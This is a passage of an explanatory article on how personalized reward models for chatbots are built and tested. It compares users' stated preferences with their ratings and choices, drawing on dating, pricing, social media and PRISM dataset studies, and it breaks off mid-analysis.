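# How well self-reported preferences validate personalized reward models

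## What a personalized reward model is and how it is tested

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a question and an answer and returns a number that predicts how much people will prefer that answer to others. Chatbot companies use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning a raw text predictor into an assistant. Developers fine-tune a language model on example answers, collect people's choices between pairs of answers, fit a reward model to those choices, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The reward model scores answers in place of the raters, who could not read all the answers that training produces. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), calls reward models "proxy objectives" because training raises the score directly and what the score stands for only indirectly.

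Most reward models are pooled, meaning that developers train them on everyone's ratings together, with no information about the individual. A personalized reward model gives a score that depends on who is asking. Researchers usually test one by comparing its predictions with ratings from the same person. A good result can be evidence that the model serves that person better, but the strength of that evidence depends on details of how these models work.

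### Learning from pairs of answers

The training data are comparisons. A rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks one. To turn picks into scores, developers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score $r$, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

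Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.7. The gap is 0.8 and $e^{-0.8}$ is about 0.45, so the probability is 1/(1 + 0.45), or about 69%. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 101.5 and 100.7 would also give 69%, and a score on its own doesn't show whether an answer is good.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a number instead of text. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example above, the loss is 0.37 if the rater picked A and 1.17 if the rater picked B. The larger loss makes training change the scores more. Training mostly ignores how strongly the rater felt, because the most common practice, according to Lambert, is to reduce graded ratings to "chosen" and "rejected". Meta added a term for the strength of preference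 when it trained Llama 2, but removed it for Llama 3 after the gains shrank.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* that when raters disagree, a pooled reward model amounts to majority voting. If 70 of 100 raters prefer the short answer, the model gives it a 70% chance of being preferred and ranks it first for everybody, including the 30 who wanted the long one. If the raters split evenly, the model rates the two answers equally and helps neither group. Li and colleagues accept that one common standard may be reasonable for factuality and safety, but they object to it for matters like style, where the majority can't decide what is right for everyone else.

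### Making the model personal

A personalized reward model has one set of parameters that all users share and a small set for each individual. Developers learn the shared set from many people, then fit the individual set to a new user from the data that person has supplied. New users usually supply very little, often 5 to 15 preference pairs according to *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025). That is too few to train a whole model, so every method also uses other people's data, and the methods differ mainly in how they use it.

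One family represents the user as a learned vector, a short list of numbers.

- VPL (variational preference learning), from Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, feeds a few of the user's labelled pairs through an encoder, which returns a probability distribution over possible user vectors. The spread of that distribution shows how uncertain the estimate is, and so which pair to ask about next.
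- PAL, from Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, places answers in a space where a person prefers whichever answer lies closer to their ideal point, and treats each person's ideal point as a weighted mix of a few prototypes that everyone shares.
- P-DPO, from Li and colleagues, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on comparisons, together with an embedding for each user. A new user without a written profile starts from a generic embedding.

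*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) makes an assumption similar to PAL's, expressing each user's reward as a weighted sum of base reward functions. It estimates the weights from 10 responses.

Another family of methods describes the user in words. Ryan and colleagues' SynthesizeMe has a language model guess why the user made each past choice, keeps the guesses that help predict the user's other choices, and condenses them into a written persona. The persona then goes into the prompt of an LLM judge (a language model that rates answers in place of a person), along with some of the user's past choices as examples. People can read the persona, unlike a vector. But a written profile does not always help. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) builds profiles from users' earlier queries and finds that reward models perform worse when the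 profiles are simply added to their input than when they have no profile. *P-GenRM* (2026) argues that a SynthesizeMe persona is static, while what people want changes with time and context.

All of these methods face a problem that Ryan and colleagues call preference attribution. A click on the left-hand answer does not show whether the user liked its content or its style. This ambiguity might average out over thousands of clicks, but ten are too few to resolve it.

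### Pairwise accuracy

The standard test holds back some of the user's comparisons and measures how often the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the user picked. This share is called pairwise accuracy. If the model orders 13 of 20 held-back pairs correctly, its accuracy for that user is 65%, compared with 50% for random guessing. With only 20 pairs, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, too large for one person's result to be informative, so papers report averages over many users of a dataset such as PRISM, in which people from around the world rated chatbot answers. Chen and colleagues also separate "seen" accuracy, measured on new pairs from people in the training data, from "unseen" accuracy, measured on people who were not in that data. Unseen accuracy is more relevant for a product that gains users every day.

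A prediction counts as correct if it matches the user's own pick, which serves as the ground truth. Ryan and colleagues formalize this assumption by giving each user a hidden reward function, which measures the "intrinsic utility" of an answer to that user, and defining the user's pick as the answer with the higher utility. This definition is convenient but strong, because it rules out the possibility that users are careless, misled or wrong about what is good for them.

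A dataset can also hide the differences that personalization depends on. Chen and colleagues point out that some preference datasets come from raters who all followed the same rigid rubric, which removes individual taste from the ratings. On such data, a pooled model can do as well as a personalized one even if people's tastes differ greatly.

### From scores to text

A reward model only scores responses, so developers have to connect it to a language model to change what a user reads. They can do this in three main ways.

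In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N candidate answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. This method leaves the language model unchanged but requires it to write N answers for every reply.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Training aims to maximize the expected score minus a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for drifting away from the original model. Ideally, the new model's probability for an answer is proportional to the original probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score. A score gap of 0.8 between two answers then multiplies the odds in favour of the better-scoring one by about 2.2 when $\beta = 1$, and by about 3,000 when $\beta = 0.1$.

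Guided decoding works while the answer is still under construction. At each step the language model proposes some likely next tokens (words or pieces of words), and the system picks the token with the highest value of

$$\log \pi(\text{token}) + \lambda \cdot r(\text{token})$$

where $\pi$ is the language model's own probability, $r$ is the personalized reward and $\lambda$ sets how much the reward counts. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, favour this route for personalization, on the grounds that a separate reinforcement-learning run for every user is unaffordable at scale and best-of-N is too slow.

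These uses depend on more than pairwise accuracy measures. Multiplying all of a user's scores by ten doesn't change the accuracy, since every pair keeps its order, and it doesn't change best-of-N either. But in reinforcement learning at $\beta = 1$, it raises the odds in the example from 2.2 to about 3,000, and in guided decoding it makes the reward outweigh the language model's own probabilities. This is a problem in practice because comparisons contain no information about scale, and Poddar and colleagues found that they had to control the size of rewards, which could vary widely between users. It is also one reason to expect the weak link that Rezk and colleagues measured between accuracy and performance in guided decoding.

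Personalizing the reward model sometimes makes almost no difference to the results. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) ran best-of-N with 64 candidates and scored each user's candidates with parameters fitted to another user. This changed ROUGE-L, a zero-to-one measure of overlap with a reference text, by at most 0.0008. The language model already had the user's profile in its prompt, so all 64 candidates were personalized before the reward model scored them.

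### Four levels of evidence

Researchers can learn about a person's preferences from four kinds of evidence, and much of the confusion about personalization comes from mistaking one kind for another. Dorota, an invented user, is a nursing student who practises drug-dose calculations with an AI assistant.

- A stated preference is what a person says in general terms they want. Dorota writes in her custom instructions that the assistant should give her hints and let her finish the calculation herself.
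- A response rating is a person's score for, or choice between, particular answers. On a Tuesday night the app shows Dorota a hint and a full worked solution side by side, and she clicks on the solution. Over the next weeks she does the same nine times out of ten.
- A behavioural choice is what a person does when it has consequences for them. When her free trials run out, Dorota pays for an assistant that hands over full solutions and lets a stricter one lapse.
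- Benefit is how much better off the person is, by outcomes or by their own later, informed judgment. In June Dorota has to work out doses alone, in an exam and then on a ward.

A personalized reward model fitted to Dorota's clicks will score solutions above hints. It might predict 90% of her further clicks, which is excellent accuracy for predicting response ratings. But that ranking contradicts her written instructions, though it matches what she paid for, and it leaves open what will happen in June.

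Dorota's instructions are evidence about her ratings only if she knows her own taste, the instructions cover the case in front of her, and the two answers differ mainly in the respect she wrote about. If the hint was also badly written, her click is little evidence of how she feels about hints. Ryan and colleagues observe that users often cannot put their preferences into words, and Li and colleagues learn part of their user embedding from feedback for the same reason.

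Inferring Dorota's behaviour from her ratings requires a different assumption: that whatever sways her in a side-by-side comparison sways her about as much in ordinary use, where she mostly sees one answer, has a deadline and pays a bill. Her ratings would also have to stay stable. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, lists ways in which people's preferences fail to meet the conditions that would justify summarising them in a single score. Preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on framing, can be circular when the options are complex, and have many dimensions.

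Inferring benefit from behaviour requires even stronger assumptions. Dorota has to understand her options, foresee their consequences, and give June as much weight on a Tuesday night as she would on reflection.

Evidence from a lower level can still predict a higher level better than the levels in between do. Dorota's instructions, for example, may well predict her exam result better than her clicks or purchases do, even though she gave up nothing to write them.

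### Revealed preferences and a person's interests

Economists have debated for decades whether people's behaviour shows what is good for them. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) defines revealed preferences as the tastes that would explain a person's observed actions, and normative preferences as the person's actual interests. Economists usually assume that the two coincide. This is often reasonable. For example, a child who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla reveals a taste that deserves respect. The assumption is harder to defend when a worker puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock. Surveys show that workers on average believe such stock is safer than a diversified fund, so her choice reflects a mistake about risk as well as what she wants.

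Beshears and colleagues name five conditions under which people's choices tend not to match their interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and trade-offs over time. Their evidence comes mostly from savings and investment. When new employees at four companies had to sign up for the retirement plan, 25% to 43% had joined after six months. When the companies enrolled new employees automatically and let them opt out, 86% to 96% were in the plan. The change in enrollment method is unlikely to have changed so many people's interests.

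People do learn when they get feedback. New credit card holders pay about four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee makes a cardholder a third less likely to pay the same fee the next month. AI users often get no such feedback. If an assistant's explanation of a drug interaction is subtly wrong, Dorota may rate it highly and never find out about the error.

Trade-offs over time fit Dorota's case most closely, and Beshears and colleagues model them with a simple example. A person discounts everything that is not immediate by half. An investment costs 4 units of effort and returns 6 units one period later. Well in advance, both the cost and the return lie in the future, so the investment is worth $-\frac{1}{2}(4) + \frac{1}{2}(6) = 1$. At the moment of action, the cost is immediate, so the investment is worth $-4 + \frac{1}{2}(6) = -1$. For Dorota, the investment is an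 evening of struggling with hints. She sincerely asks for hints on Sunday and sincerely prefers the solution on Tuesday. Choosing which preference to serve requires a judgment about which of her two views should count, and more data on her Tuesdays will not settle that. Beshears and colleagues accept that such cases need further normative assumptions.

They do not conclude that behaviour is useless, or that outsiders should decide. They describe six imperfect ways of getting at interests:

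- modelling people's errors explicitly and subtracting them
- making people choose actively, without a default
- giving more weight to the choices of experienced people
- averaging over many people's noisy choices
- asking people what they want
- giving more weight to informed choosers and disinterested experts

Asking people what they prefer is on the list, despite the standard objection that their answers don't commit them to anything. About 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the previous year while trying to. An account of smokers' interests based only on their cigarette purchases would leave out this important evidence. But self-reports can also mislead. At one company, two-thirds of the employees surveyed thought they were saving too little. A third of those planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. Beshears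 and colleagues want self-reports to have "some standing", but don't treat them as the ground truth.

Machine-learning papers use "revealed preference" more loosely than economists do. Many apply it to response ratings, to distinguish them from what users say in surveys. But a rater gives up nothing by clicking on one answer over another in a study, so by the economists' standard the click is closer to a self-report than to a purchase. A machine-learning paper that contrasts stated with revealed preferences may therefore be comparing two self-reports, one about preferences in general and one about a particular answer.

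To infer what people want from what they choose, an algorithm needs an assumption about how people choose. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people usually pick the answer that is better for them, and do so more reliably when the difference is large. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that a tiny error in such an assumption can produce a huge error in the inferred reward, if the assumption is wrong about exactly the actions in the data. They also proved that, under a condition that rules out such contrived cases, the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the assumption. Their experiments in simulated grid worlds and a lunar-landing game supported this second result.

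The bound is proportional to Bradley-Terry's error, so it offers little reassurance about chatbots if that error is large. Dorota consistently clicks on replies that offer relief tonight. The formula has no term for this bias, so it ends up in her reward function as though it were part of what is good for her. Pairwise accuracy cannot reveal the mistake, because the held-back clicks have the same bias.

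## What people say and what they choose in dating, shopping and social media

Dorota's written instructions conflict with her clicks. Researchers in other fields have studied mismatches like this for decades. Psychologists have compared people's descriptions of an ideal partner with the people they are attracted to. Economists have compared the prices people say they would pay with the prices they actually pay, and computer scientists have compared the posts people engage with and the posts they want to see. The mismatches differ in size and cause, and behaviour is not always the better guide to what people want.

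### Partner preferences

Eastwick and Finkel (2008), in *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Revisited*, recruited 163 undergraduates for speed-dating. One to two weeks beforehand, the students rated how much physical attractiveness, earning prospects and a personable character mattered to them in an ideal partner, and how much each would matter in a speed-date. Each student then went on 9 to 13 four-minute dates, rated every partner on the same characteristics, and reported how much they desired that partner. Afterwards they said yes or no to meeting each partner again. These answers had some consequences, because two students who both said yes could contact each other.

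Each student went on enough dates for Eastwick and Finkel to estimate what he or she responded to. If a student's desire rises steeply with how attractive he finds his dates, attractiveness matters to him, whatever he wrote beforehand. Eastwick and Finkel calculated how steeply each student's desire rose with each characteristic and correlated these slopes with the students' stated preferences. Of 72 correlations, two were significantly positive, about as many as chance alone would produce, and one was significantly negative.

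The students' statements were fairly stable. For example, the importance they gave to an ideal partner's earning prospects correlated at 0.53 with the importance they gave them a month later. But the statements predicted poorly whom they liked. When asked, men gave more importance to looks than women did, and women gave more importance to earning prospects than men did. In the speed-dating data, attractiveness predicted romantic interest about equally well for men and women (correlations of 0.43 and 0.46), and earning prospects also predicted it about equally well for both (0.19 and 0.16).

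A slope estimated from a dozen dates is noisy, which makes a real correlation harder to find. The range of partners was also narrow. Li, Yong and colleagues defend stated preferences in *Mate preferences do predict attraction and choices in the early stages*, and their co-author Sng gave one reason in ASU News' *Do men and women really look for different things*. Speed-dating events for students and professionals may include few people with very low status or attractiveness. Someone who mainly wants to avoid such partners can't show it if none attend. Sng reported that people's choices came closer to their ideals once the researchers corrected for this.

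*A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger test, with 10,358 people in 43 countries. Participants rated how desirable 35 traits were in an ideal partner. They then rated one real person on the same traits, either their current partner or, if they were single, the person they would most like to be with, and answered six questions about their feelings for that person.

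People felt more warmly about partners who matched their ideals, by 0.37 standard deviations for each standard deviation of closer match. But most people want similar things, such as loyalty and honesty. Replacing each person's own ideals with the sample's average ideals gave the same effect of 0.37. Using only what was distinctive about each person's ideals reduced it to 0.19. In a model that included both, the distinctive part had an effect of 0.11 and the shared ideal had an effect of 0.34.

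When researchers validate a personalized reward model against stated preferences, a user's profile may predict their ratings well simply because it lists qualities nearly everyone likes, such as clarity and accuracy. To show that the profile captures something about the individual, they need to test whether it predicts that user's ratings better than an average profile does. They need the same test for the priorities that people state for AI answers in the PRISM dataset.

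Stated ideals for single traits predicted romantic feelings less well than ideals for all 35 traits together. On average, a person's stated ideal for a trait changed how strongly that trait predicted their feelings by only 0.04. Eastwick and colleagues calculate that a study would need about 4,475 people to detect such an effect reliably, so the null result from 163 students is compatible with a small real effect. Stated ideals also had little individual variation to predict, since differences between people in how much a trait mattered explained about 3% of the variation in romantic feelings when participants rated four acquaintances each.

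Ideals were most predictive for traits on which people disagree. The effect was 0.13 for religiosity and close to zero for warmth, which almost everybody wants. If AI users are similar, their instructions will be more informative about things users disagree on, such as tone or length, than about accuracy.

People also misjudged which traits mattered most. "A good lover" ranked 12th of 35 in stated importance but was the strongest predictor of romantic feelings. "Patient" ranked 10th in stated importance and 18th as a predictor. Men understated the importance of looks by about six ranks and women by about 13.

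People may adjust their ideals to fit the partner they already have. To check this, Eastwick and colleagues surveyed a separate American sample twice, about three and a half months apart. Among the 189 people who had started a relationship in between, the distinctive part of their earlier ideals predicted their feelings for the new partner, with an effect of 0.24. Among the 687 who were single both times, it barely predicted their feelings for the person they most desired (0.01). The researchers have no firm explanation for the difference. They also relied on participants' own ratings of their partners' traits. Happy people may see their ideals in whomever they are with, so the effects would probably shrink if partners described themselves.

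### Insight into one's own reasons

Eastwick and Finkel explain their results with a paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of its experiments, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have affected their choice.

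Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to what sways them. When asked for their reasons, people rely on a theory about why someone would plausibly like such a thing. The theory is sometimes right, and people from the same culture tend to share it. That would explain why Eastwick and Finkel's students gave stable answers, with the usual differences between men and women, that bore little relation to whom they were attracted to. A rater of AI answers could similarly prefer an answer because it is longer and sincerely explain that it was more helpful.

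Eastwick and Finkel add a second explanation, the cold-to-hot empathy gap. When people are calm, they underestimate how differently they will feel when excited. Someone may tell friends over coffee that she wants a reliable partner and then fall for someone unpredictable. She might know her calm preferences perfectly and still wrongly predict whom she will fall for.

### How much of taste fits into words

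Stated preferences can also be incomplete because some of what people like is hard to describe. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much of people's taste written criteria can capture. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields and 317 million naturally occurring judgments, such as upvotes, paper acceptances and prizes, and used them to build 42 prediction tasks.

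For each task, Spangher and colleagues used language models to search for criteria that predicted success. A criterion for a research paper might be that it compares its method with appropriate baselines. An LLM judge scored every text on these criteria, and a model combined the scores into a prediction. A second model also learned from the full texts and the outcomes, so it could pick up qualities that none of the criteria described. They call the second model's advantage over the first the articulability gap.

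They measure accuracy by how often a model ranks a successful text above an unsuccessful one, so guessing scores 0.5. On upvotes for short stories in a Reddit writing forum, the criteria scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The criteria therefore achieved (0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5), or about 57%, of the full model's improvement over guessing. Increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimated that adding more would raise it to at most 0.668.

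Criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, and 61% to 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. Experts' selections were easier to put into words than crowd votes. In fiction, the criteria explained best-of lists as well as the full model did.

What the criteria miss affects which text is chosen. When the two models disagreed about which of a group of papers would be highly cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria-based one. Nobody has shown that the gap consists of tacit knowledge (things people know but cannot say). Spangher and colleagues interpret it that way after ruling out alternatives such as weak judges and too few criteria. Their criteria were machine-written or mined from existing guidelines, and an expert in the field might write better ones.

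The study's main limitation for personalization is that it measures shared taste, and its equations put an individual's own taste in the same term as random noise. Still, the results suggest that language can express much of what people like, provided the descriptions come from something other than introspection. A persona inferred from a user's past choices, like the ones SynthesizeMe writes, might therefore predict the user's preferences better than a profile the user writes unaided.

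### Hypothetical and real payments

Economists often need to know what people would pay for something that is not yet on sale, or that nobody sells, like clean air. When asked, people tend to name more than they would actually pay, which is called hypothetical bias. Researchers measure it by asking some people a hypothetical question and having others, or the same people later, pay real money for the same thing. One team did this with members of a church group, using an electric juicer.

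*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) combined 83 comparisons from 28 such studies. It included only comparisons that used the same method for the hypothetical and real values, because a change of method can itself create a gap. The median ratio of hypothetical to real value was 1.35, so a typical group that says it would pay $13.50 actually pays $10. The mean was 2.60 because a few ratios were very high, the largest about 25. The bias also grew with the amount. In the simplest model, a hypothetical $7.18 corresponds to a real $3.89, and a hypothetical $26.55 to a real $10.24.

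Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, found that people overstated what they would pay by 21% on average, based on 115 comparisons from 77 studies of consumer products. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a meta-analysis of 462 observations from 87 valuation studies, found that they overstated it by a factor of two. The types of goods studied may explain part of the difference, since Murphy and colleagues found weak evidence that the bias is larger for public goods. The 21% figure seems more relevant to ordinary products, and it is a reason to discount the hypothetical bids for chatbots in PRISM-X, an experiment in which people tried models trained on their own ratings.

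An overstated answer can still be informative. In Murphy and colleagues' simplest model, hypothetical values explained 83% of the variation in real payments, with both on a logarithmic scale. If everybody overstated by the same percentage, ranking products by stated value would still give the correct order. But the data are group averages, so they do not show how well one person's stated price predicts what that person pays.

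Asking people to choose, instead of asking for a price, does not reliably remove the bias. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when questions asked people to accept or reject a price or pick between options. But Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods, which typically infer the price from choices or rankings, were less accurate than asking about price directly. The indirect methods overstated real values by a further 10 percentage points, according to IfM's *Quick but not dirty*, a summary from Schmidt's institute. Reward models also learn from choices in which nobody pays, and this conflicting evidence gives little reason to assume that the format alone makes those choices realistic.

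### Preferences constructed when someone asks

Murphy and colleagues note that economists have no comprehensive theory of hypothetical bias. The psychologist Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) could help explain it. He argued that people often have no existing preference to report, so they form one when asked, and how the question is asked affects the result.

His main evidence is the preference reversal. In an experiment at a Las Vegas casino, gamblers considered pairs of bets like this one:

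- Bet A gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- Bet B gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets return 9 chips on average, and the gamblers chose them about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen A put a higher price on B. A price is an amount of money, so people naming one pay more attention to the 79 chips, whereas people choosing between the bets give more weight to the chance of winning.

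The gamblers were playing for real money, so high stakes do not guarantee a consistent preference. If Slovic is right, asking people generally what they want from an AI can give different results from having them compare two answers side by side, because each question draws attention to different considerations. Neither result has to be a mistake. A researcher who treats one as the ground truth for the other assumes that both measure the same thing.

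### Engagement and what users want to see

Social media companies rank posts largely by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes, replies and shares. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested how well this serves users. They recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the ten posts that Twitter's algorithm ranked highest and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about each post, including whether they wanted to see posts like it.

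Among political posts, 62% of the algorithm's selections expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. Hostility towards the reader's political opponents appeared in 46% of the algorithm's political posts and 38% of those in the chronological feed. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selections overall, so engagement was a reasonable guide to what they wanted in general. It was a poor guide for politics, because users liked the algorithm's political selections less than the political posts in the chronological feed.

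The researchers then re-ranked the collected posts by the users' own answers, which reduced the amount of angry, partisan and hostile content. But users tended to want posts from their own political side, so a feed built on their answers could reinforce echo chambers. Milli and colleagues did not run the re-ranked feed over time, so they could not observe whether it left people happier or better informed.

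Milli and colleagues call the users' answers stated preferences, but they are closer to response ratings because the users were judging particular posts. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that a general profile of a user's wishes would have ranked the posts well.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan offer an explanation for such results in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). They model a user as having two decision systems. The impulsive system keeps consuming whenever the next item is tempting, and the reflective system weighs the item's value against other uses of the time. The platform can measure only how much the user consumes.

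In a simplified version, a feed opens with five good posts. Each is worth 3 units to the user on reflection and takes up time worth 1 unit, so the five bring a net gain of 10. Every later post is worthless but takes up the same amount of time. The reflective system would stop after the fifth post, but before each further post the impulsive system has a probability $p$ of continuing. The user therefore reads $p/(1-p)$ worthless posts on average.

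| Probability $p$ that impulse wins | Average posts read | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 24 | −9 |

A platform that wanted only to please its users would still pick the last feed if it took reading as a sign of pleasure. More data on reading would not fix this, because the extra posts look the same in the logs as the good ones. The user's decision to open the app is more informative, because a reflective user who foresaw the loss in the last row would delete the app, and engagement would drop from 24 posts to none. Heavy use is not necessarily a bad sign, since better content can also raise engagement.

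### Deciding which measure to trust

None of these gaps shows by itself which measure is right. That depends on what the researcher wants to know and why the two differ.

What people actually pay is usually a better guide than what they say they would pay. A hypothetical price is a forecast, and a real payment shows whether it was correct. Paying also means giving up something else the money could buy, which is easy to forget in a survey. Murphy and colleagues assume that real payments are unbiased measures of value. That is reasonable for estimating demand, but a real payment doesn't show that the buyer is better off with the product.

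In the Twitter experiment, the case for trusting users' answers over their clicks is stronger. Clicking takes almost no effort, and people can do it hundreds of times without deciding to spend the evening that way. Asking whether they want posts like the one shown gives them a moment to reflect. But people may also give the answer that sounds respectable, and the echo-chamber effect shows that giving people what they sincerely want can have bad consequences. Later evidence could help settle which to trust, such as whether users regret the time they spent or keep a feed once they can switch it off.

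The dating studies don't show whether people's stated preferences or their choices are the better guide to a good partner. Desire after a four-minute date doesn't measure how good a relationship would be, and a student who overlooked her stated wish for a dependable partner may have chosen badly. Eastwick and Finkel followed their students for only a month, which was too short to find out.

When an AI user's profile and ratings disagree, a developer could start by showing the user the pattern. If Dorota learned that she picks the full solution nine times out of ten, she might say she had misjudged her own taste and rewrite her instructions. That would suggest she had limited insight into her preferences, and her clicks would be the better evidence. She might instead ask the app to hide solutions on weeknights, which would suggest that she picks them on impulse, despite a preference she still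 holds. If her answer changed with the wording of the question, she might not yet have a settled preference for a reward model to learn.

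## Stated priorities and ratings in the PRISM dataset

The public PRISM dataset lets researchers compare what people say they want from a chatbot with how they rate its answers, much as Eastwick and Finkel did with speed-daters. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, in November and December 2023. Each participant spent about 70 minutes filling in a survey and then talking to several of 21 language models.

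In the survey, participants moved sliders, recorded as numbers from 0 to 100, to show how far they agreed with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". The other statements covered helpfulness, good writing, safety, creativity, multiple viewpoints, fit with the participant's own values, and personalization. Participants also described in their own words how an AI should behave.

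Most participants then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial. Up to four anonymous models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. The conversation then continued with the top-rated model. Afterwards the participant rated how well that model's first answer had done on seven of the survey's attributes and how much each attribute had mattered in choosing it.

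The sliders record participants' stated preferences, and the scores record their ratings of the models' responses. Kirk and colleagues call the ratings "contextual preferences" to avoid misusing the economists' term "revealed preferences". PRISM has no data on participants' behavioural choices or on whether they benefited.

### What participants said they wanted

Nearly everyone rated helpfulness, factuality and good writing as important, with averages of 90, 89 and 87, so these ratings contain little information about any one person. People disagreed much more about whether an AI should reflect their own values, where the average was 54 and the standard deviation 26.

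The written answers vary more. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted all 1,500 answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness came up in 49%, and no other value came up in more than a quarter. But people meant different things by truthfulness, with some wanting sources for every claim, some expert opinion, and some an AI that voices unpopular views. Two people who both give factuality 95 on the slider could therefore prefer opposite answers to the same question. Many also distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request, which a slider can't record.

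The written answers averaged 40 words. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat them as "top of mind" preferences, influenced by whatever the person had recently seen or read. The percentages they report are approximate, because two people sorting the same answers agreed only moderately.

Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the sliders and the reasons participants later gave for their choices. Someone who had called safety very important was not much more likely to say they had chosen an answer for its safety. Kirk and colleagues offer several explanations. People may struggle to describe their preferences in general terms, or may say what they think the researchers want to hear. A person may care about safety but find none of the four answers safe, or never raise a topic where safety matters. Someone may also care about safety in general but still enjoy talking to an unfiltered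 model during a paid study.

### Which answers got higher ratings

Kirk and colleagues' comparison was between two kinds of self-report. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared the sliders with the ratings themselves, using 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 participants. (This is a different Chen from the one behind PAL.)

They first estimated what people reward. For each answer they computed twelve features from its text. Seven were meant to match the survey's attributes, such as similarity to the prompt for helpfulness, or the number of phrases like "on the other hand" for multiple viewpoints. The other five were things the survey had never asked about: length, lists and headings, positive tone, praise for the user, and refusals or reminders that the speaker is an AI. Then they fitted this regression:

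$$\text{rating} = \alpha_{\text{conversation}} + \sum_k \beta_k x_k + \mu_{\text{model}} + \pi_{\text{position}} + \varepsilon$$

The term $\alpha$ absorbs whatever the answers in one conversation have in common, including the prompt and the rater's generosity. If one person rates four answers 90, 80, 70 and 60, and another rates the same four 50, 40, 30 and 20, the regression treats the two sets of ratings alike. The term $\mu$ absorbs each model's general popularity, so if a popular model happens to write long answers, its popularity isn't attributed to length. The term $\pi$ absorbs the effect of the answer's position on the screen. The coefficient $\beta_k$ is the number of extra rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in feature $k$, with the other features held constant.

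Length had the largest weight. Answers one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more points. Similarity to the prompt had a weight of 3.69, lists and headings 1.93, and coherence 1.58. Refusals and AI disclaimers lowered ratings by 2.14 points. Phrases urging caution made almost no difference (0.05). Together, the five features missing from the survey explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven designed to match it.

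These associations don't show that people like length for its own sake. Kirk and colleagues had told the models to keep answers to about 50 words, and the median answer had 57. At that length, a longer answer probably often contains another fact or example. Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints. Length was still associated with higher ratings later in the conversation, when people compared two answers from the same model, but the weight fell to 1.84.

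### Whether priorities predicted ratings

Chen and colleagues then let the weights differ between people according to the sliders. Because some people push every slider high, they converted each person's importance scores into relative ones, by subtracting the person's average and dividing by the person's standard deviation. Someone whose seven sliders average 80 with a standard deviation of 10, and who gives helpfulness 90, has a relative importance of 1 for helpfulness. The weight of attribute $k$ for person $i$ is then

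$$\beta_k + \gamma_k S_{ik}$$

where $S_{ik}$ is the relative importance. If people reward what they say they value, $\gamma_k$ should be positive. For helpfulness it was 0.69, so this person's predicted weight on similarity to the prompt would be 3.69 + 0.69, or 4.38.

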